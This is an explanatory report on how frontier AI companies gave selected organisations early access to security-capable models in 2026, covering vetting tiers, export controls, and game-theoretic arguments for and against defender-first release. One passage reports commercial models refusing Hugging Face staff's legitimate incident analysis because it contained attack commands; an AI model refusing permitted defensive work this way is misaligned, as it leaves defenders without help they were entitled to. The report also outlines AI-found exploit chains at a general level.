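# Who Gets Early Access to Frontier AI, and Who Gains or Loses

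## How frontier AI is released and who has received it first

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models. For several years, a new frontier model normally went on sale to everybody soon after its announcement, sometimes with a waiting list. Any customer who accepted the standard terms and paid could use it, which the industry calls general availability. In 2026, however, all three companies gave some of their strongest models, or the versions with the fewest restrictions, to selected organisations first. Early access means using a model before other customers can buy it, and the head start is the time until everyone else has an equivalent.

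Frontier models from these three companies run on the company's computers or a cloud provider's, and customers send them text and get text back. Customers can run a model themselves only if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Individuals and small offices usually subscribe to a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude. A firm that wants the model inside its own software uses the API, an interface between programs, and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds.

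Every request to a frontier model passes through machines that the company controls, so the company can choose which requests to answer and sell one model as two products. On 9 June, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, though these did not include attempts to get round the classifiers.

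Most of the restrictions concern computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. A patch is a software change that fixes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about. A published vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

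One case from the summer of 2026 includes all five steps. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used a security model to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. The model found this zero-day and a second one, which together made an exploit that could break out of the protected area around V8's memory. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which wrote a patch and gave the main flaw the number CVE-2026-15903. The first two steps would have been the same if a criminal group had run the model on the same code.

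### Why access is scarce

That overlap between defence and attack is the reason the companies give most often. Anthropic began the practice on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), which described a model called Claude Mythos Preview that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and wanted better safeguards before offering similar abilities to everyone.

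OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to measured danger. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) explains this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests.

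The second cause of scarcity is computing capacity. Every answer takes time on specialised chips, and a company can sell more than its chips can deliver. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and based access on how customers paid. Those who paid by the amount of text, through the API or a consumption-based Enterprise contract, had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost until 22 June, and then only by buying usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again. Similarly, OpenAI has an especially fast version of GPT‑5.6 Sol that runs on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, and in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it promised this version to selected customers first while capacity grew.

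Governments are the third cause. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit the technology foreigners may receive, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

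Two weeks after that order, the government put milder pressure on OpenAI, asking it to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Four gates

A customer who wants a frontier model with few restrictions needs the company's approval. An approved customer can still be held back by the price, the usage limits, the customer's country, or whoever controls the customer.

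Approval is the newest and most elaborate gate. Anthropic runs it through the Cyber Verification Program, which on 6 October absorbed Project Glasswing and an older scheme for less capable models. Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges, and the programme loosens those blocks in three tiers. Anthropic's terms page, *Cyber Verification Program*, described the tiers as follows at the start of December.

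| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in each review |

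Higher tiers require more documentation. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit in its own name. Smaller firms with neither must instead have a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. A firm with only one certified tester and no accreditation or CVE credit is therefore limited to Defense Access. Every tier also requires applicants to have security controls, and the two upper tiers add background checks and organisation-controlled devices.

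OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removes the outer filters that screen security requests to the general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse fewer requests. On an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% in its ordinary form and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Daybreak Red. The rate under Blue stays low because the model's own training still makes it decline the most dangerous work. Both tiers admit approved individuals as well as organisations.

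Frontier AI is priced like any other product, but the first buyers often did not pay the listed price. Anthropic covered early use of Mythos Preview with up to $100 million in credits, and has since cut the price of the Mythos line from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page, and open-source projects can get free security scans under the Cyber Mission that Anthropic (2026) announced in October.

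Usage limits cap how much customers can use the model in a given time, regardless of the price they would pay per token. A researcher approved for Mythos on Anthropic's Pro subscription can use it only with extra credits. Customers on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined before they need credits. On OpenAI's API, each customer's caps depend on the account's usage tier, according to the developer page *Daybreak Red*.

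The fourth gate concerns the country a customer works in and who has power over that customer. The June order was its bluntest form. Afterwards, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. The gate also applies to ordinary applications. Anthropic's October edition of *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including its legal environment and the risks that somebody could compel it to hand over access or that the capabilities would end up elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria do not include a list of eligible countries, so an applicant abroad has to apply to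 find out whether it qualifies.

### The releases of 2026

The table lists the main releases in order. In the last column, "equivalent" means a model that is equally strong at ordinary work. The column also shows where the public version still blocks security tasks.

| Date | Model | First users | Who chose them | When others got an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | Anthropic | 9 June, as Fable 5, which blocks security work |
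| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after talks with the US government and others | 9 June, as above |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: all paying customers. Mythos 5: Glasswing members | Anthropic, with the US government, for Mythos 5 | Same day, except for security and biology work |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody: Anthropic suspended both | US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals | Both back on 1 July |
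| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval | 9 July, general release |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved customers in Daybreak Red | OpenAI | No general release; from November, every Daybreak Red customer |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | OpenAI | Promised to paying customers "in the coming days", without the strongest security abilities |
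| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1, under the new three tiers | Security teams that apply and qualify | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Fable 5.1, already public, blocks most security work |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A select group within Daybreak Red | OpenAI | No general release; the rest of Daybreak Red "over the coming weeks" |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic | Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with blocks |

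Glasswing's first members were mostly very large organisations. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with one non-profit, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Anthropic later added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most members. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

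That criterion measures reach, which can differ from size. A few volunteers can maintain code that much of the internet relies on, and Anthropic offered open-source maintainers a way to apply. But neither announcement groups the roughly 200 members by staff or revenue, so the number of small organisations among them is unknown.

Accounts differ on who chose the first users of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* that the government had approved them. In early July, Axios' *Scoop* cited an unnamed source as saying that the administration had approved general release after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was necessary and pointing to a 2 June executive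 order that bars mandatory federal licences for releasing AI models. The same order told the administration to set up a classified process by August for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced hacking abilities. On either account, about 20 companies had exclusive access to GPT-5.6 for thirteen days.

By autumn, staged release was common practice. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. OpenAI was also staging releases regularly by then. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth security model of the year, and the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, had also required an application.

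An organisation that would not be approved to use a restricted model, or would not apply, can hire a firm that has been approved. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Sophos among the firms that may use Daybreak models on their customers' behalf. The customer receives the findings and fixes but not access to the model. Anthropic allows a similar arrangement, which it calls a managed service, once it has approved the particular service. This is probably the most realistic way for an organisation without security staff to benefit from a restricted model, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the number or size of the customers served this way.

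### The terms at the start of December

Mythos 5.2 is currently the top model in Anthropic's restricted line. Security teams apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists apply through a parallel program. Everyone else can buy Fable 5.2. The two models perform almost equally on work that Fable 5.2 does not block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

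Since October, Anthropic has mostly made access faster and wider. In October it aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now aims for two days on Defense Access, though Red Team reviews have taken longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. In October it did not accept applications from companies that wanted to build products for their own customers on these models. It now accepts them, but only for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

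OpenAI widened its programme on 5 November. Alongside GPT-6 Cyber, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of Daybreak Red, created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and extended early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

However, Defense Access, the tier open to the smallest applicants, will tighten its login rules on 15 December. It will require a phishing-resistant login method and stop accepting long-lived API keys, the fixed passwords that many programs use to identify themselves. Anthropic recommends that members switch to short-lived credentials before then.

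## The case for giving selected organisations access first

The companies justify early access partly on the grounds that most organisations depend on a small number of suppliers for their operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security products. Windows alone runs on more than 1.4 billion devices. If Microsoft uses a frontier model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people with no access to the model. Attackers also exploit this dependence. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to IT management software, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations.

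### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic applied this reasoning when it enlarged Project Glasswing in June. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on, which is why Anthropic estimated that a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it reached that estimate, which covers only the harm a successful attack would do. The benefit of early access depends just as much on how far it lowers the chance of such an attack, and Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for that.

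Anthropic's second reason is that early access gives defenders more time. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, attackers would get the capability by mid-2027 whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the purpose of Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before then. A joint report by three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, similarly warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop.

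The remaining reason is control over who uses the model. Anthropic can examine 200 organisations one at a time, and each new member had to meet its security requirements before getting access. It cannot do the same for the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that it thinks will eventually need the strongest security tools. In early June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level security abilities to the public, so vetting served in their place.

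### Three approaches to differential access

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders better or earlier access to a capability than attackers. In 2025, a year before Glasswing, researchers developed a framework for it that has three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous AI systems.

| Approach | Risk it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, sometimes with subsidies or early access to encourage defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
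| Manage Access | Medium, and some higher | Verified users in tiers, with fewer restrictions for the most trusted | Checks slow down legitimate defenders |
| Deny by Default | Highest, such as giving a small criminal group the hacking ability of a state | A select few; others may receive findings or test attacks as a service | Most defenders are unprepared if attackers obtain a similar system |

Real-world risk is hard to measure, so the framework uses a model's ability as a proxy. It borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no security skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A company tests its model in several areas of security and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Glasswing in April, with about 50 members and no general release planned, was close to Deny by Default. The three tiers Anthropic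 introduced in October are a fairly typical case of Manage Access.

The company then has to choose its defenders, which the framework ranks by maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can use an AI tool. Criticality is how much other people depend on it. Developers of major operating systems, large cloud providers and leading security vendors rank high on both, and the researchers call them Keystone Defenders. Utilities such as power and water companies are highly critical but often have old equipment and little AI expertise. They also have priority, although the researchers suggest reaching them mainly through the vendors and service firms that already look after their systems. Independent security researchers and universities come next, because they are capable but less critical. They are also numerous and hard to oversee, so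 they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much stronger. A typical small business ranks low on both maturity and criticality and gets the public version.

Every candidate should also meet a baseline that includes a moderately good security record, ways of monitoring how staff use AI, and a history of resolving incidents. Established companies can document these things more easily than small ones. The researchers acknowledged that tiers could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced defenders. They also expected strong commercial incentives to drive some of the adoption of frontier AI among the largest suppliers. They still argued for helping those suppliers move faster, because attackers tend to start using new tools sooner.

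Approving suppliers also doesn't address misconfiguration, a large class of problems in which somebody has set a system up badly. The researchers reviewed five attacks between 2015 and 2021 on pipelines, power grids, water systems and industrial plants, and misconfiguration was the main weakness in all five. Colonial Pipeline, for instance, had a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity. A supplier could use the best model to fix its product and still have customers who leave a login like that open.

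### The Oracle's Gambit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the argument about time as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker.

The AI company moves first, deciding how many weeks to keep its new model from the attacker. If there is no delay, the release is public. With any delay, called a pre-release, the defender gets the new model at once while the attacker goes on using the previous one. The company can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

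This decision sets each side's capability, which the game represents as the chance of succeeding at a task in one week. The five tasks are finding a flaw, writing an exploit, working backwards from a published patch to an exploit, writing a patch, and testing a patch.

The defender and attacker then play for 48 weeks over up to three flaws, with one move each per week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then reaches all users gradually over nine weeks. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also study it to learn what it fixes. The damage from an attack is *d*(1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage when nobody has the patch and *c* is the share of users who have installed it. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week to get the expected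 damage for each release decision.

Finally, the company compares its options. Its payoff from a delay of *W* weeks is

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *kW*

where *u* is the defender's welfare (the expected damage as a negative number, less a small cost for each action the defender takes) and *k* is what each week of delay costs the company. It chooses the *W* with the highest payoff.

The result arises because the defender's route is longer than the attacker's. If an attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and the average time for a route is the sum of the averages for its steps. The table applies this to a single flaw, using the study's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Claude Mythos Preview as the new one. It leaves out the possibility that the attacker studies the patch.

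| Release decision | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both use the old model | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Public release: both use the new model | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Pre-release: only the defender uses the new model | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker gains more. In the full game, moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's welfare, which went from −13.8 to −13.2. Welfare therefore depends much more on the gap between the two sides than on the level they share. For Mythos Preview, the company's best choice was a 24-week pre-release. Compared with a public release, this reduced the attack frequency to 0.27 and improved welfare by 3.5, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has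 patched.

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them while playing five roles: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, it based its estimates on benchmark results and the companies' own reports on five AI models. For Mythos Preview, the average estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers then drew 150 random sets of rates for each new release, based on the average and spread of the estimates. A pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these sets.

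That percentage shows that the result holds despite disagreements among five roles played by the same language model, which probably share most of their errors. It is not the probability that a pre-release is the right policy. The 24-week figure has even weaker support, because the best delay was 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two. The researchers also had no data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which the best delay was neither zero nor the maximum. They say the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. The direction of the result is more believable, because it mostly depends on the defender's route being longer than the attacker's, and patches do take time to reach every computer in an office.

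Two assumptions that matter more for early access as companies practise it are that no rival releases an equivalent model and that nobody steals the company's own, so the attacker in the game can get a better model only from that company. This leaves out the risk that makes Anthropic hurry. If a competitor published a comparable model in week 10, the gap would close then, whatever delay the company had chosen.

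The game also has a single defender, who finds, patches and ships everything. It represents users only by how quickly they install patches, a speed the researchers took from the software industry's average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw. No organisation in the game loses by waiting for access, and the cost of delay covers the company's losses but not its customers'. The game therefore supports giving the model to defenders before attackers, but it cannot help a company choose between a large defender and a small one. Landolt and colleagues list different kinds of defenders and competition between AI companies as future work.

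### Do the most users mean the largest firms?

Giving many software suppliers early access would protect a lot of people. Apple and Microsoft have enormous numbers of users, as well as security staff who can act on what the model finds. But the protection gained from approving an organisation is roughly the number of people who depend on its code multiplied by the fall in the chance of a successful attack. A large bank writes much of its code for its own operations, so approving it may protect fewer people than its size suggests.

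FFmpeg, by contrast, is free software for encoding and decoding video. Volunteers do most of the work on it, and a huge number of other programs use it. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The trade publication Capacity reported that by June, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of these, or about six per project, were of high or critical severity.

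The 2025 framework would give these maintainers the same priority and extra support as a water utility, because someone who looks after widely used code without a security team is also critical and has low maturity. In June, Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it would favour in later expansions. Reach is therefore a defensible criterion for early access, but it justifies starting with the largest firms only where those firms also have the greatest reach.

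The need for vetting is a better reason to favour large companies, since they can usually show that they protect their logins and monitor their staff. Anthropic weakened this case too when it argued in August that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output such as a patch. A maintainer who receives only a list of flaws therefore does not need a bank's security controls. The free scans under Anthropic's Cyber Mission work this way. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service called OSS Scanner that sends reports to open-source projects that opt in.

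However, nobody reviews those reports before they go out, so the maintainer has to work out which ones are real. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October it added that Glasswing members had found many vulnerabilities but that risk had not yet fallen enough, and that open-source defenders were severely short of resources. The most practical argument for giving large firms access first is that they can assign people to finish the job. For small maintainers, the same bottleneck is an argument for paying somebody to do the work. Most of the funding Anthropic has announced for open source is instead credits for using Claude. Its Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits, starting with a few large grants to organisations that help maintainers. The direct donations Anthropic announced in April, which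 a foundation can spend on people, came to $4 million.

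## The case against selective access

Critics of selective access also want defenders to stay ahead of attackers, but they doubt that approving some organisations before others achieves this. Some argue that it delays small defenders more than capable attackers. Others don't trust AI companies to decide who deserves a head start, or think that access does little for an organisation without staff to use it. Several of these critics wrote in June 2026, when US export controls had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This was much harsher than vetting, because even defenders Anthropic had already approved lost access.

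### Attackers can use other models

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe argued from long experience in the industry that attackers could break into most networks well before modern AI. Whenever his employers paid testers to attack them, the testers succeeded to an alarming degree. He reasoned that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding criminals back, AI should already have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he saw none. He concluded that better models help defenders more than attackers because defenders start so far behind.

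In a second essay, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...* (2026), Saxe added that attackers are unlikely to rely on models such as Claude or GPT, because the companies that run them watch for abuse and block it. Attackers can instead download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Saxe thinks open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. He would therefore have the companies offer their models' strongest security abilities widely on their own servers, with monitoring and a fast response to misuse. Wide access would also bring in open-source enthusiasts and academics, and he notes that graduate students and professors did the foundational work on earlier methods of finding vulnerabilities automatically.

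The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a similar argument and supports it with two comparisons. The first uses CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, on which AI agents reproduce real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, scored 66.6%, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The second comes from Aisle, a startup that sells vulnerability repair. It gave eight small or cheap models the code in which Mythos Preview had found a much-publicised flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

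Aisle's test was easier than the task Mythos Preview had performed, because somebody had already picked out the relevant code, and finding a few bad lines in an entire operating system is a large part of the work. Detecting a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Aisle's result does not show that a small model could do the same. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. The evidence that small models match Mythos Preview is therefore fairly good for spotting known kinds of flaw but much weaker for complete attacks.

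The security leaders who protested against the June order relied on the same distinction. More than 40 of them signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The White House seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. The signatories replied that GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, could do this too. But Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a fully autonomous attack. His argument supports selling Fable 5 to everyone more than it supports releasing Mythos.

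Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, thinks restricting access to strong models fails in practice because a defender needs the same abilities to judge how serious a flaw is. She also gave the best argument for the restrictions, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. They do little to stop government hackers, who already have advanced abilities. But a strong model puts years of expertise within reach of people who lack it, so withholding it limits how many people can carry out a sophisticated attack, even if the best attackers find a way round.

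That benefit may already be shrinking. Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He acknowledged that nobody could yet simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. At the time, such models mostly made expert attackers faster.

Saxe's argument also weakens his own side's case, because if attackers rarely need new vulnerabilities, an organisation loses less by waiting for a model whose special strength is finding them. The problems Saxe considers most urgent include exposed administration pages, logins without multi-factor authentication, and old software with known flaws. Many organisations could fix these today if they had the staff. He hopes AI agents will eventually do much of this work, but expects that building reliable systems around the models will take a great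 deal of innovation.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, is clearer evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. In July, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff tried to use commercial frontier models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on the company's own machines. The think tank CEPA cites this as a reason to embrace open models.

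Hugging Face therefore found a substitute, but few organisations are as well equipped to run one. Daniel Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that some organisations may be unable to run a model even if anyone can download it. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. Commey also cautions that one incident does not show how often commercial models refuse legitimate defensive work.

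### How long each side waits for a substitute

Commey's paper turns the dispute into a mathematical model. Suppose that a company withholds a new AI model. Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for an adequate substitute, such as a rival's product, an open-weight release or a stolen copy. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate *r*. The chance that a group has a substitute after *t* years is then

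1 − exp(−*rt*)

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and the average wait is 1/*r* years. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the position after six months. The last column is the number of percentage points that publishing the model would add, since everybody would then have it. Opportunistic attackers are people who would attack only if a suitable tool were easy to get.

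| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after six months | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 13 months | 38% | 62 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 30% | 70 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | About 100 points |

The numbers illustrate Saxe's argument that publishing the model helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. The last row illustrates Baloo's counterargument that the people who gain most from publication are attackers who would otherwise have nothing.

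These rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute, and this argument for publishing reverses if defenders are the faster group. The table also treats the model as equally useful to both sides, but elsewhere Commey assumes that it is somewhat more useful to a sophisticated attacker (1.10) than to a defender (0.95). Multiplying each group's gain by its value gives 0.68 for attackers and 0.67 for defenders after six months, so the defenders' advantage disappears. It returns after about seven months, when still more attackers would have had a substitute. This calculation leaves out a benefit in Commey's full model that comes from having many defenders who each know different software.

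The full model adds the harm from attacks, the benefits of wider use and the cost of being unable to recall a published model. Commey then compares four policies:

- permanent controlled access
- a defender-first period followed by publication
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with few restrictions

With the starting values, the best policy is a defender-first period of 1.72 years. It scores −1.067, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112 and well ahead of permanent control at −1.459. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because the longest period he allowed was two years.

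Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first period in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, permanent control was best in 32.3% of combinations. The harm from opportunistic misuse also had a large effect. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least harm and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

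Commey therefore does not conclude that release is always better. He also defines "publication" as giving everyone the AI model's parameters, a more drastic step than the companies have taken with Claude or GPT. Anthropic can still monitor Fable 5, change its safeguards or switch it off. A broad release that keeps this control should have some of the benefits of publication without its irreversible downside, but Commey does not model it as a separate policy.

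Commey's conclusion is closer to that of Landolt and colleagues than his title suggests, since both models favour a defender-first period under their main assumptions. The important difference is that Commey's attackers can obtain a comparable AI model from somebody else. As they become faster at this, the security benefit of the head start falls towards zero.

### AI companies as judges

A company that chooses the first users also decides which firms have better tools than their competitors. Organisations spent the two months after April lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios argues that access to models now matters too.

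The R Street Institute expects large firms to do better under any selective access system, because they can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff while startups are still getting established. It noted that many of the defenders OpenAI first approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber were already in Project Glasswing. The institute would prefer to leave such decisions to the market.

Commey gives an economic reason to distrust the companies' choices. Controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue, its customers' dependence on it and the data it collects from their use, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that gets these benefits while excluded defenders suffer the harm may restrict too much. Commey also describes the opposite failure, where a company publishes a model too freely to make it an industry standard and other people are harmed by its misuse.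 Anthropic has a further conflict of interest, because it sells a scanning product called Claude Security while deciding which other security firms may build on Mythos.

The Stimson Center, in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), is more worried about control over ordinary users. At launch, Fable 5 users saw a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead, except when Anthropic's safeguards suspected distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less scrupulous companies will follow the precedent.

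Companies can address some of these concerns by improving their procedures, without abandoning vetting. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, which published criteria apply and what excluded applicants can do about it. Anthropic has answered part of this by publishing the requirements for its three tiers. The options after a refusal matter most to small firms, because they are more likely to lack the certificates and references that the upper tiers require.

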